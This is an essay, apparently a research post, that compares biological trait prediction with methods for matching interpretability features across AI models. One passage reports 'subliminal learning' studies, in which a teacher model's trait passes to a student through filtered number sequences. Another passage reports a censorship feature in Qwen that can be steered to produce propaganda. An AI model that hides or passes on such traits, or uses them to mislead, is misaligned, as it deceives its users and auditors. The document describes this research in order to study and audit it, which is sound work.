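Leaving out one genome at a time is a fairly easy test, because that genome's close relatives stay in the data. Fujiyoshi and colleagues ran a harder test by removing whole genera, families or orders. Without relatives from the same genus, accuracy fell sharply for preferred growth temperature, motility and cell shape. For genome size, the correlation stayed above 0.5 even without relatives from the same family. A test on AI models could also be too easy if it held out one version of a model but kept the others.

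Langille and colleagues also predicted the gene content of whole microbial communities and compared it with the DNA in the same samples. They measured the average distance from each community's members to their nearest relatives with sequenced genomes, in changes per site in the 16S gene. The rank correlation between predicted and measured gene abundance was 0.82 for samples from the human body, where the distance was 0.03, and 0.81 for soils, where it was 0.17. The correlation was only 0.25 for mats of microbes from very salty water, where the distance was 0.23. Some of that drop is probably an artefact, because researchers had sequenced too little of the mats' DNA to measure gene abundance well.

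The high correlations overstate how well the predictions work. Sun, Jones and Fodor (2020), in *Inference-based accuracy of metagenome prediction tools varies across sample types*, shuffled each gene's abundance among the samples, which should have ruined the predictions. In one soil sample, the correlation fell only from 0.85 to 0.84. Microbes everywhere need many of the same basic genes, so a prediction can score well without containing anything specific to the sample.

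*PICRUSt2 for prediction of metagenome functions* (Douglas, Maffei and colleagues, 2020) reported a similar result for the program's successor. Average correlations on seven sets of samples were 0.79 to 0.88, but predictions with the microbes' labels shuffled still reached 0.77 to 0.84. When the program predicted which genes differed in abundance between two groups of samples, 38% to 58% of the predicted differences also appeared in the sequenced DNA, compared with 22% to 42% for shuffled labels. A second way of processing the real DNA agreed with the first on only 57% to 67%. The tree therefore adds information about what makes a sample distinctive, but much less than a correlation above 0.8 suggests. For the same reason, a catalogue of AI features has to predict better than a plain list of common features.

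Sun and colleagues ran a similar test and found that the predictions were reasonably useful for human samples but much worse for other animals and soil. This is probably because biologists have sequenced far more of the microbes that live in people. In one comparison of rural and urban people, statistical results from predicted genes had a correlation of 0.46 with results from sequenced genes.

### Where ancestry misleads

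Convergence is one reason ancestry fails to predict some traits. We can predict that a dolphin breathes air and produces milk from its relationship to other mammals. But sharks are a better guide to its body shape because they also need to move quickly through water, even though they are only distantly related to dolphins.

Bacteria can pass genes to unrelated neighbours as well as to their descendants, a process called lateral gene transfer. A bacterium may therefore have a gene that all its close relatives lack but that a distant species in the same habitat also has. The tree of organisms then does not match the history of that gene, even if it is correct for most of the genome.

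Predictions were still mostly accurate in Langille and colleagues' tests. Average accuracy was 0.99 for basic functions such as copying and reading DNA, and 0.95 for genes that deal with the environment, which bacteria exchange more often. The worst group scored 0.82. PICRUSt can also flag unreliable predictions by estimating how quickly each gene family changes and giving wider confidence intervals to families that change often. The researchers suggested adding information about habitat, so that predictions would use both ancestry and a shared way of life.

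No such adjustment can separate two strains with identical 16S genes, so they get the same prediction even if one has recently acquired new genes.

### Predicting what a gene does

Biologists usually infer the function of a newly discovered gene from related genes, which come in two kinds. Orthologs are genes that separated when one species split into two, such as the genes for the alpha chain of haemoglobin in humans and mice. Paralogs separated when a gene duplicated within a genome, as the genes for the alpha and beta chains did. Many biologists assumed that orthologs keep the same function while a duplicate can evolve a new one, an assumption called the ortholog conjecture.

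Nehrt, Clark and colleagues (2011), in *Testing the Ortholog Conjecture with Comparative Functional Genomic Data from Mammals*, tested the conjecture on more than 8,900 human and mouse genes. They measured how similar two genes' functions were by comparing the genes' entries in the Gene Ontology, a database that describes gene functions in standard terms. Contrary to the conjecture, paralogs often had more similar functions than orthologs with similarly close sequences. When a randomly chosen gene's closest match by sequence within its family was an ortholog, that ortholog also had the most similar role in the cell's processes only 33% of the time. The researchers concluded that a protein's function depends more on the cell it works in than on its sequence.

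One of their own examples suggests another explanation. The human and mouse versions of the gene *MAP4K2* have protein sequences that are 94% identical but a functional similarity of only 5%. The human gene had 45 terms in the database and the mouse gene had 13, which may only mean that biologists had run different experiments on them.

*Resolving the Ortholog Conjecture* (Altenhoff, Studer and colleagues, 2012) found that this kind of bias was widespread. Two genes get more similar descriptions if the same article describes both, or if the articles describing them share an author. Paralogs within a species shared an article about 40 times as often as orthologs did. Nehrt and colleagues had checked the effect of shared articles, but not of shared authors. Altenhoff and colleagues excluded both, and also corrected for the tendency of any two genes from the same species to have more similar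 entries.

With these corrections, a comparison of 395,328 gene pairs from 13 species found that orthologs were more similar in function than other related genes. In two species of yeast, the similarity beyond chance was 0.36 for orthologs with a single counterpart in the other species and 0.20 for the remaining related pairs. The difference was largest for a protein's location in the cell and smallest for its molecular function. Sequence similarity barely mattered, with a correlation of about −0.02.

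Later work also mostly supports the conjecture, using evidence that depends less on what biologists chose to study. Chen and Zhang (2012), in *The Ortholog Conjecture Is Untestable by the Current Gene Ontology*, noticed that the recorded functions of orthologs had become more similar relative to those of paralogs over five years of database updates. Genes don't change that fast, so the change must have come from the records. Chen and Zhang then compared measurements of gene activity, which were more similar between orthologs than between paralogs. *Tissue-Specificity of Gene Expression Diverges Slowly between Orthologs, and Rapidly between Paralogs* (2016) likewise found that orthologs tend to stay active in similarly narrow or broad ranges of tissues. Activity is only a partial guide to function, but together with the corrected database results, it makes it fairly likely that orthologs are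 modestly more similar in function than paralogs.

Genes with no common ancestor can also have the same function. Omelchenko, Galperin and colleagues (2010), in *Non-homologous isofunctional enzymes*, describe a 1998 search of enzyme classes, which biologists define by the reaction the enzymes speed up. The search found 105 classes containing proteins with no detectable sequence similarity to each other. In 34 of these, the proteins also had, or probably had, different folded structures, which indicates that they evolved independently. The evidence is weaker for the other 71, because sequences with a common origin can diverge until their similarity is no longer detectable.

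Grouping enzymes only by ancestry would separate unrelated enzymes that catalyze the same reaction. Grouping by reaction would put these enzymes together, but it wouldn't predict their sequence or structure.

### When to rely on relatives

The clearest evidence on when to use each kind of prediction comes from work on how fast microbes can grow. *Improved maximum growth rate prediction from microbial genomes by integrating phylogenetic information* (Xu, Zakem and Weissman, 2025) compares predictions from ancestry with predictions from a pattern in the genome itself. Several short DNA sequences can often code for the same protein building block, and fast-growing species favor the ones that let them make proteins quickly. A program called gRodon estimates growth rate from this preference, so it doesn't need a close relative with a measured growth rate.

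The researchers had growth rates for 548 species. They cut the evolutionary tree into between 10 and 410 branches and predicted the growth rates in each branch using data from the others. The more branches they used, the closer the nearest known relatives were. The spelling method's error stayed about the same throughout, while the tree method's error was higher with distant relatives and lower with sufficiently close ones. The tree method was more accurate for fast growers with close relatives, but the spelling method was more accurate for slow growers at every distance.

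This happened even though growth rate had a λ of only 0.106 in bacteria. By the formula above, a λ that low would leave about 99% of the variance unexplained even if the prediction used a nearly identical relative. A single λ for the whole tree can therefore be low even when the closest species strongly resemble each other. Ancestry's predictive power also depends on the environment. *The predictive power of phylogeny on growth rates in soil bacterial communities* (Walkup et al., 2023) found that ancestry explained 31% of the variation in growth rates within an ecosystem on average, but only 14% across ecosystems.

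Biologists can also predict some traits directly from how the organism works. *Statistical prediction of microbial metabolic traits from genomes* (2023) tested predictions of which carbon sources bacteria can feed on. Simulating the chemistry worked well for a few sugars with simple pathways, such as melibiose and raffinose. For most other sources, similarity between related bacteria was a strong basis for prediction.

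The best rule therefore depends on the trait and on the distance to the nearest known relative, and a researcher can often estimate both before making a prediction. Xu and colleagues applied this in a program that averages the growth rates estimated from the tree and by gRodon, weighting them according to the distance to the five nearest relatives and the growth rate that gRodon predicts. The combined method had a mean squared error 31% lower than gRodon's, with most of the improvement at short distances. For species with no close relatives in the data, its predictions were nearly the same as gRodon's.

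## The case for grouping features by when they activate

Grouping by activation similarity is the closest equivalent of phenetics for AI models, although interpretability researchers don't seem to have borrowed it from biology. A researcher gives two models the same text, records how strongly each latent fires on each token, and groups latents with similar records. The researcher doesn't need to know where either model came from, which helps because developers often don't disclose their training data or whether they trained on another model's outputs. The models can also differ in size and design, as long as both can process the text.

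The rule also suits existing catalogues. Neuronpedia's labels describe the texts on which a latent fires, so if a latent in a new model fires on the same texts, the old label should fit it about equally well. This rule also has the most evidence of the three, going back to image classifiers in 2015. Its main drawback is that someone has to run the new model. Until someone does, activation similarity can only show how often each feature turned up in other models.

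### Correlation over shared text

The usual measure is the Pearson correlation. If aₜ and bₜ are the activations of two latents on token t, and ā and b̄ are their averages, then

r = Σ(aₜ − ā)(bₜ − b̄) / √(Σ(aₜ − ā)² × Σ(bₜ − b̄)²)

Suppose a text has six tokens, the first two in French, and a French latent in one model has activations (4, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0). A latent in another model with activations (2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) correlates with it perfectly, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. A latent with activations (1, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0) fires on the same two tokens but more strongly on the second, and its correlation with the first latent is 0.71.

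Correlation also avoids most of the trouble that shared absences caused for pheneticists. Two latents that each fire on one token in a thousand, but never on the same token, have a correlation of about −0.001. If half of their firings coincide, the correlation is about 0.5.

Models split text into tokens differently, which makes their activations harder to compare. Many researchers therefore compare only models with the same tokenizer, the program that does the splitting. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) instead steps through the models' token lists together until the latest tokens in each list spell out the same stretch of text. It then compares the activations at the end of that stretch.

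### One partner or several

After the correlations are tabulated, the next step is to pair the latents. Many-to-one matching pairs each latent in model A with its most correlated latent in model B, even if several latents in A share a partner. One-to-one matching uses each latent only once and picks the set of pairs with the highest total correlation.

One-to-one and many-to-one matching can disagree badly. Suppose latent A1 correlates at 0.9 with B1 and 0.3 with B2, while A2 correlates at 0.8 with B1 and 0.1 with B2. Many-to-one matching pairs both A1 and A2 with B1. One-to-one matching separates A1 from B1, the most correlated pair, because matching A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives a higher total correlation (1.1 rather than 1.0).

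*Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) used both methods on neurons. The researchers trained four image classifiers of the same design from different random starting weights, and all four had accuracies within 0.2 percentage points of each other. The researchers then correlated the neurons' activations over a large set of photographs. For most first-layer neurons, the two methods chose the same partner. Where they differed, the one-to-one partner was often much worse. Li and colleagues suggested that one network might use six neurons to represent faces and another five, so one-to-one matching would leave the sixth with an almost unrelated partner.

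That problem is worse for dictionaries, because their size affects how finely they divide a feature. If one dictionary has a single base64 latent and a larger one has three, the three can't each have a separate partner. Many-to-one matching seems better for a catalogue, though it can put a general feature and its special cases in the same group.

Even with many-to-one matching, the correlations in the first layer fell from nearly 1 for the best-matched neurons to about 0.3 for the worst, and matches were generally poorer in the middle layers. Li and colleagues concluded that the networks shared a core of features and that each also had some of its own. When they tried mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships, seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same. The choice of formula mattered less here than in the phenetic classification of the lizard, crocodile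 and bird.

### From neurons to latents

Neurons in language models matched much less well. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) reports that *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) found only 1% to 5% of neurons to be universal across models trained from different random starts. Superposition probably explains much of this, because if a neuron responds to several unrelated features, its counterpart in another model would have to respond to the same combination.

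Latents did better in Bricken and colleagues' pair of one-layer models, and Wang and colleagues extended the test to two models of different designs, Pythia-160M and a Mamba model of similar size. Pythia is a Transformer, the design behind most current language models, in which each token can draw directly on earlier ones. Mamba carries a running summary of the text forward. The researchers trained a dictionary of 24,576 latents after each of Pythia's 12 blocks and Mamba's 24. They then searched all the Mamba latents for the one that had the highest correlation with each Pythia latent over a million tokens of web text.

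The average best correlation was 0.74, and more than 30% of Pythia's latents had a match above 0.95. Neurons compared in the same way showed almost no similarity.

A perfect score of 1 isn't a realistic standard for these numbers. The average was 0.76 between two Pythia models trained from different seeds, and 0.81 between two sets of dictionaries trained on the same Pythia model. So retraining the dictionaries alone accounts for most of the shortfall from 1, and switching from Pythia to Mamba, which has a different design, lowers the average by only 0.02 more than changing Pythia's seed. For over 60% of Pythia's latents, the best match in Mamba was about as good as the best match in the other Pythia. The search may slightly overstate Mamba's similarity, because Mamba has twice as many dictionaries and so twice as many chances of a good match.

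Matching latents also tended to be at the same relative depth in each model. A latent at layer 4 of Pythia's 12 usually matched one near layer 8 of Mamba's 24. Readers of a catalogue could use this to guess where in a new model to look for a feature.

This is good evidence that a small language model's design has little effect on which features it learns. It is less informative about the effect of data, because both models were trained on the same large collection of text, the Pile.

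Wang and colleagues found that matched pairs with correlations near 1 were mostly latents for a single token, such as a punctuation mark, a digit or a word ending. Pairs for more complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. The researchers think two such latents can respond to the same theme but activate most strongly on different examples of it, as in the French example with a correlation of 0.71. Pairs with very low correlations mostly had no clear meaning.

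A catalogue that accepted only correlations above 0.95 would therefore consist largely of features that people could have predicted without it. A lower threshold would add more of the abstract features that auditors care about, but also more false matches. GPT-4o's ratings of the latents' complexity supported this pattern, so a catalogue could use a lower threshold for complex features, though someone would have to choose its value.

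### Comparing whole feature spaces

Two models could also arrange their features in the same way even if many individual matches are poor. To test this, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024, *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*) paired latents by activation correlation and then compared the geometry of the paired directions.

One of their measures, representational similarity analysis, calculates the distance between every two latents in model A and between their partners in model B, then correlates the two lists of distances by rank. For example, if the latents for Monday and Tuesday are close together in model A and far from the latent for French, the same should be true of their partners in model B. The other measure, singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), drops the directions with little variation, then finds the combinations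 of the remaining coordinates that correlate best across the two models. Rotating either model's space changes neither score, and the models can have different numbers of dimensions.

Lan and colleagues compared eight pairs of models, including Pythia-70m with Pythia-160m and the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 with the 9-billion-parameter version. They found high similarity in the middle layers and in groups of latents on one theme, such as emotions. They counted a similarity score as significant if fewer than 5% of random shuffles of the pairs of latents would match it.

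Random pairing is an easy baseline to beat. The researchers had also removed pairs that fired mainly on punctuation, spaces and similar tokens, which raised the scores considerably, and kept only pairs that shared at least one keyword among their top five tokens. The main analysis also excluded latents that shared a partner. The results therefore describe latents that had already matched fairly well, and can't show how much of a whole dictionary two models share. Most of the main comparisons were within one developer's model family, so common training data may explain part of the similarity.

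Researchers can also compare which inputs two models represent as similar. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) found each input's ten nearest neighbours in both models and measured how many were the same. The overlap was usually higher for sparse autoencoder codes than for raw activations, especially between models that handle different kinds of input. This suggests that differences between raw activations partly hide features the models share.

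### Training one dictionary on several models

Matching separate dictionaries after training adds the randomness of each dictionary to the real differences between the models. A crosscoder avoids this by training a single dictionary on both models at once. With the equations from *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (2025) in slightly simpler notation, the activations x₁ and x₂ of two models on the same token produce one shared code f, from which the crosscoder reconstructs both:

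f = ReLU(E₁x₁ + E₂x₂ + b)

x̂₁ = D₁f + c₁

x̂₂ = D₂f + c₂

ReLU sets negative scores to zero. Latent 500 has one activation but two directions, column 500 of D₁ and column 500 of D₂, so we don't need to match features between the models. If only one model has the feature, the other model's column should be close to zero. But the code depends on both models' activations, which is inconvenient for studying one model alone.

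The method in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, developed for vision models, removes that dependence. For each batch of training images, one randomly chosen model supplies the code, and every model's decoder has to reconstruct its own activations from it. In *SPARC* (2025), each model has its own encoder and produces its own code, but all of them must use the same set of active latents. The loss is

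L = Σₛ error(xₛ, Dₛzₛ) + λ Σₛ≠ₜ error(xₜ, Dₜzₛ)

where zₛ is the code from model s. The second sum penalises a code from one model that reconstructs another model's activations badly.

Ognev and colleagues trained all three on four language models from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families, each with about one to two billion parameters. They then measured explained variance on new text.

| Method | What selects the active latents | Average explained variance |
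|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs | Each model's own encoder | 0.83 |
| Universal SAE | One model's encoder | 0.76 |
| SPARC | All four models together | 0.73 |
| SPARC | One model alone | 0.61 |
| Crosscoder | All four models together | 0.57 |

A shared dictionary can evidently represent much of what separate ones do, even for models from different companies. The averages for the crosscoder and SPARC are low partly because both did very badly on Gemma, where the crosscoder scored about 0.23 and SPARC scored about 0.25 when it used Gemma alone. Ognev and colleagues were comparing these methods with their own and reimplemented the crosscoder and the universal SAE, so other researchers might get better results from them.

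Joint training favors latents that work for every model, so it can exaggerate how much the models have in common. For a typical SPARC latent, the four models' 50 strongest activations shared 34 positions when the models selected latents together, and none when each model selected alone. Ognev and colleagues attribute this drop mainly to Gemma, which used only about a quarter of the dictionary when selecting alone. Whatever the cause of the drop, joint selection itself produces some of the overlap measured under it.

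Results from models encoded separately are more convincing. In Ognev and colleagues' shared dictionary, two models typically had 37 of a latent's 50 strongest positions in common, compared with 15 for separate dictionaries matched afterwards. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) describes using adapters to connect each model to a common space with a single sparse autoencoder. For 590 candidate features, the median Jaccard similarity between two models' sets of top-activating inputs was 0.569, which means that two sets of equal size would have about 73% of their inputs in common.

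### Rotating one model into another's coordinates

A network's coordinates are arbitrary, so the directions in one model's dictionary are usually meaningless in another model. Suppose one model represents French by the direction (1, 0) and computer code by (0, 1), while a second uses (0, 1) for French and (−1, 0) for code. If we apply the first model's dictionary to the second model, French text activates the code latent, and code activates neither latent. Rotating the dictionary's directions 90 degrees counterclockwise corrects both errors.

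Orthogonal Procrustes alignment finds the best such rotation from data. Put the new model's activations in a table X and the catalogued model's activations on the same tokens in a table Y, with one row per token and the average subtracted from every column. The method then finds

R = argmin ‖XO − Y‖, where OᵀO = I

The condition restricts O to rotations and reflections, which preserve all lengths and angles. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. The exact solution is R = UVᵀ, where USVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of XᵀY. Both models need the same number of dimensions, though a method called Atlas-Alignment applies the same idea with a more general linear map.

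McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, trained a sparse autoencoder on one of nine copies of Pythia-70m, each trained from a different seed, and applied it to the others. Without alignment, the mean explained variance ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 across layers and was negative at most of them. Aligning each pair of models with one rotation per layer raised it to between 0.85 and 0.99.

The rotations looked random. Their average distance from the identity matrix was 31.99, and uniformly random rotations in 512 dimensions would average about 32. McCann concludes that the models learn the same features in randomly rotated coordinates. In *Features of SAEs are universal*, his online summary of the work, he invites scrutiny of the randomness claim and notes that he hasn't tested models above 10 billion parameters.

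The recovery in explained variance is weaker evidence for shared features than it looks. McCann trained a much smaller model to track nested brackets and gave the dictionary random noise with the same average and covariance as the real activations. The dictionary reconstructed this noise with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98, even though noise has no features. A dictionary can therefore score very well on activations that match the real ones only in average and covariance, so a rotation that aligned only the main directions of variation might do nearly as well as McCann's.

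Firing patterns are a better test, and they showed a more modest result. On the Pythia models, the average correlation between a latent's activations on one copy and on another was at most 0.075 before rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 after it. Depending on the layer, 15% to 51% of latents had correlations above 0.5 after rotation. The rotation therefore transfers much of the dictionary, but a user who copied every label across would get many wrong.

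### Why the directions seemed to match already

McCann also trained a dictionary on each copy separately and compared their directions, without any rotation, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. On Pythia, the best matches averaged 0.91 to 0.93. He takes this to mean that the decoders match while the encoders don't, and that high cosines had misled earlier researchers.

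But a random rotation doesn't explain this. If the second model's French direction is a randomly rotated version of the first's, the cosine between them should be close to zero. In 512 dimensions, the best match among 4,096 random directions, the number in each of McCann's dictionaries, would have an average cosine of about 0.16. If the dictionaries had found the same features in rotated coordinates, their directions should have matched well after the rotation and hardly at all before it.

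The most likely explanation is that the dictionaries started from the same random directions and didn't move far, though McCann doesn't report whether they shared an initialisation. If two directions start out identical and drift in unrelated ways, each can move about 16 degrees before the cosine between them falls to 0.92. McCann trained the dictionaries on 256 sequences of 256 tokens, about 66,000 tokens in total, while Ognev and colleagues used 3.9 million positions. With so little data, the directions may have stayed near their starting points, though that also depends on how many times he went over the data.

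Stable training wouldn't solve the puzzle, because the more reliably a dictionary finds a model's real features, the more its directions should rotate with the model. Training may not be stable anyway. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) found that dictionaries trained on one model from two seeds shared only 30% of their latents, although EleutherAI, their research group, mentions earlier evidence that dictionaries of McCann's type are more stable. Retraining the dictionaries from different starting directions would settle the question with fairly little compute.

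The high cosines don't count against grouping features by activation. McCann calls cosines the standard measure of universality, but Bricken, Wang, Lan and their colleagues all matched latents by their activations. Activations can be compared across models even when directions can't, because rotating a model's space and its dictionary together leaves every latent firing on exactly the same tokens.

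### Fur, dogs and the choice of inputs

The main objection to grouping features by when they activate is that different features can activate together. For example, fur and dog-body detectors could do so in the image classifier that Olah and colleagues studied. The classifier had to tell apart about a hundred kinds of dog, so its training photographs contained many furry dogs.

Suppose that one detector turns on for dogs and another for fur, and that each is either on or off. If a test set of 1,000 pictures has 100 furry dogs, 20 other furry things and no dogs without visible fur, the correlation between the detectors is 0.90, higher than most of the matches that Wang and colleagues found. Another set of 1,000 pictures has 100 furry dogs, 300 other furry things such as cats and coats, and 100 dogs without visible fur, such as silhouettes. On that set, the same two detectors have a correlation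 of 0.10.

Using broader inputs helps distinguish features, because two detectors that respond to different properties will activate differently on any input that has one property without the other. A high correlation over varied inputs is therefore much better evidence that two features detect the same property than an equally high correlation over a narrow set. However, the researcher has to include the right inputs without knowing in advance which features need separating. Some properties also occur together so consistently that ordinary text will never separate them, and then only artificial examples or experiments on the model's internals can.

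Pheneticists had nearly the same problem with traits. In a table with a row for each latent and a column for each token, the tokens act as traits, and adding more tokens of one kind can change which latents look most alike. If nearly all the code in the text is Python, a Python latent and a general code latent will look almost identical, much as adding traits found only in birds made the crocodile look more like the lizard.

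Unlike the taxonomists, AI researchers can draw tokens at random from a known collection of text, so the correlations have meaningful margins of error for that collection. But no collection suits every purpose. Wang and colleagues used general web pages, while Ognev and colleagues used English pages selected for educational value.

Random sampling also works poorly for rare features. A feature that fires on one token in a million would have fired about once in Wang and colleagues' sample, too rarely to match with any confidence. Features for backdoors or biological weapons may well be that rare in ordinary text. To match them, an auditor would have to write or collect relevant examples. The fur-and-dog problem would then return, because examples that are all about biological weapons can't separate a latent for biological weapons from one for weapons in general.

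## The case for grouping features by shared training lineage

A researcher who knows which model a new one was derived from can predict many of the new model's features before anyone runs it. Grouping by activation similarity can't do this because it requires the new model's activations. Lineage may also help with rare features, such as those for biological weapons, which are hard to match by their activations. If a model has such a feature, its fine-tuned copies probably have it too.

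Grouping features by shared training lineage is the counterpart of cladistics, which groups organisms by common ancestry. But a model can descend from another in at least three ways, and each passes on something different.

### Weights, outputs and data

The most direct kind of descent is through weights. A developer who fine-tunes a model continues its training on new data, so the new model starts from its parent's weights instead of random numbers. Developers also merge models by averaging their weights, prune them by removing layers or individual weights, and "upcycle" them by adding layers or extra components. *Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) covers all of these as ways to reuse a model.

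A model can also descend from another through distillation, in which a developer trains a student model on text or probabilities that a teacher model produces. The student can pick up the teacher's knowledge and habits, but it has to form the underlying features itself.

Shared training data is the loosest kind of descent, since neither model came from the other. It mainly affects which features are worth forming. In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) grouped the activations of several models into clusters, which they treat as concepts, and measured how much an English sentence and its Mandarin translation activated the same clusters. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was higher for true translations than for randomly paired sentences by 0.001 in GPT-2, whose training text was mostly English, by 0.024 in Llama 3.1 8B, and by 0.039 to 0.049 in three Qwen3 models.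 Training data is the obvious explanation, though the models also differ in other ways.

A model can have more than one kind of ancestor. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B started from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen3 8B base model and then trained on reasoning text that DeepSeek-R1 wrote.

Feature directions stay comparable across models without realignment only when the models share inherited weights. A fine-tuned copy starts with exactly its parent's feature directions, and its later layers already read features from those directions. Fine-tuning could rotate the whole space only by changing all the weights that write to it and all the weights that read from it in step. This would leave the outputs unchanged, so it would not lower the training loss. A student model trained on a teacher's text from random weights forms its own arbitrary coordinates, and nothing in the text would push them towards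 the teacher's.

### How much survives fine-tuning

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, measured how many features persist when a developer turns a base model into a chat model. They trained a crosscoder with 73,728 latents on the middle layers of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The length of a latent's direction in each model shows how much that model uses it, and they compared the two lengths with the score

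Δ = ½(1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

which is 0 if only the base model uses the latent, 1 if only the chat model does, and 0.5 if both use it equally. They counted a latent as shared if Δ was between 0.4 and 0.6, which means that the shorter direction is at least 80% as long as the longer one. By this standard 62,373 latents, or 85%, were shared. Only 134 belonged to the chat model alone (Δ above 0.9) and five to the base model alone.

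The directions also mostly stayed close. For 61% of the shared latents, the cosine similarity between the latent's directions in the two models was above 0.9. Random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would nearly always have a cosine between −0.05 and 0.05. Minder and colleagues started each latent with the same direction in both models, which can inflate cosines and may have done so in McCann's dictionaries. But they trained on at least 100 million tokens, far more than he did, so the starting directions should matter much less.

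The count of 134 is probably too low, because this kind of crosscoder is biased towards shared latents. It keeps the latents that reduce the total error most, so a latent that reduces each model's error by 0.6 is kept over one that reduces the chat model's error by 1.0 and does nothing for the base model. Minder and colleagues therefore measured how well each latent's chat direction explained the base model's activations, relative to the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model. Of the 3,176 latents that leaned furthest towards the chat model, 301 had ratios below 0.2 and 2,035, less than 3% of the dictionary, had ratios below 0.6.

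Narrower fine-tuning added even less. The researchers compared Gemma's chat model with a medical version of it, and a small Qwen-based reasoning model with a version that had undergone more reinforcement learning. They found no latents exclusive to the fine-tuned model in either comparison.

However, the few features specific to the chat model matter a lot. They include latents for harmful requests, for false statements by the user, and for questions about the model's own feelings. To test their effect, the researchers ranked 3,176 latents by how strongly they leaned towards the chat model, then added each half separately to the base model's activations and fed the result into the chat model's later layers. Over the first nine tokens of a response, the top half closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's own predictions, while the bottom half closed only 6%. A catalogue that copied the base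 model's entries to its chat version would therefore be right about most features but miss several that an auditor needs.

Minder and colleagues couldn't tell whether these latents represent new features or old ones that now fire in different situations. The difference would matter to a cladist because only a new feature is a derived trait of the chat model.

Specht and colleagues studied a longer lineage, that of Tulu 3, a chat model built on Llama 3.1 8B. Its developers released a copy after each stage of training: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. Specht and colleagues scored how similarly two models grouped the same tokens into concepts, with 1 meaning identically. Every pair of stages scored above 0.8, and the last two stages scored about 0.85 to 0.86 against each other at most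 layers. Supervised fine-tuning changed the groupings most. Llama and Qwen models of similar size scored substantially lower against each other.

The raw scores make the persistence look stronger than it is. In later layers, the method leaves about 60% of tokens outside any concept, and it treats any two of these tokens as alike. If every token were either fully in a concept or fully outside all of them, two unrelated groupings would score about 0.64. On that assumption, a score of 0.8 is a little under halfway from chance to perfect agreement, and 0.855 is about 60% of the way.

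Qwen models with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters also aligned strongly with each other, even though models of different sizes can't simply share weights. The similarity within a family may therefore come as much from shared data and training methods as from inherited weights.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A shared starting point can also affect what a model learns from another model's outputs. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a teacher model a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait and trained a student model on the rest. The student often acquired the trait anyway when it had the same base model as the teacher, but the researchers did not observe this when the base models differed.

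They also proved a result that helps explain why. Let the student's weights be θ and the teacher's θ + Δ, where Δ is small. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by roughly JΔ, where J is a matrix of how much each output changes with each weight. If the student takes one training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

ηJᵀJΔ

where η is the step size. The dot product of this change with Δ is η‖JΔ‖², which can't be negative. Imitating the teacher on any input at all, including lists of numbers, therefore never pushes the student's weights away from the teacher's trait, and usually pushes them towards it. If the student starts from unrelated weights, its J is different and the argument fails.

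This would be a strong point in favour of lineage, because a model's ancestry could reveal a trait that nobody could find by reading its training data. But the effect seems fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied it mainly in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a small Gemma model. They fine-tuned the students with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each original weight matrix W₀ unchanged and adds a correction:

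W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here α scales the correction, and B and A are narrow matrices that restrict it to at most r independent directions, where r is called the rank. Before training, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers to questions such as what its favourite animal was. After training on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves, it did so in 1.0% of answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights.

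Transfer also depended on the prompt. A student trained at rank 8 with a prompt calling it ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers under the same prompt, but in 0.9% under Qwen's usual one. Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1. Cloud and colleagues had found it consistently in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. A catalogue therefore shouldn't list a teacher's traits for every student that shares its starting point. These results don't contradict the finding that teacher and student must share a base model, which Nief and colleagues didn't test. The experiments also measured behaviour, so they don't show that teacher and student had matching features.

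### Features that one family has and another lacks

A catalogue based on lineage would have a natural place for features found in only some families. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) looked for such features in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Jiralerspong and Bricken modified the crosscoder to reserve a small part of its dictionary for each model alone.

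In Qwen's part, the researchers found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Suppressing the feature made Qwen answer more truthfully, and strengthening it made Qwen produce propaganda. Qwen also had narrower features for official positions on Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism, and strengthening it made Llama assert American superiority.

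To check that these features were exclusive to one model, Jiralerspong and Bricken fitted a linear map between the two models' activations, used it to translate each feature's direction into the other model, and steered that model with the translated direction. The party-alignment feature had almost no effect in Llama, and the American exceptionalism feature had none in Qwen.

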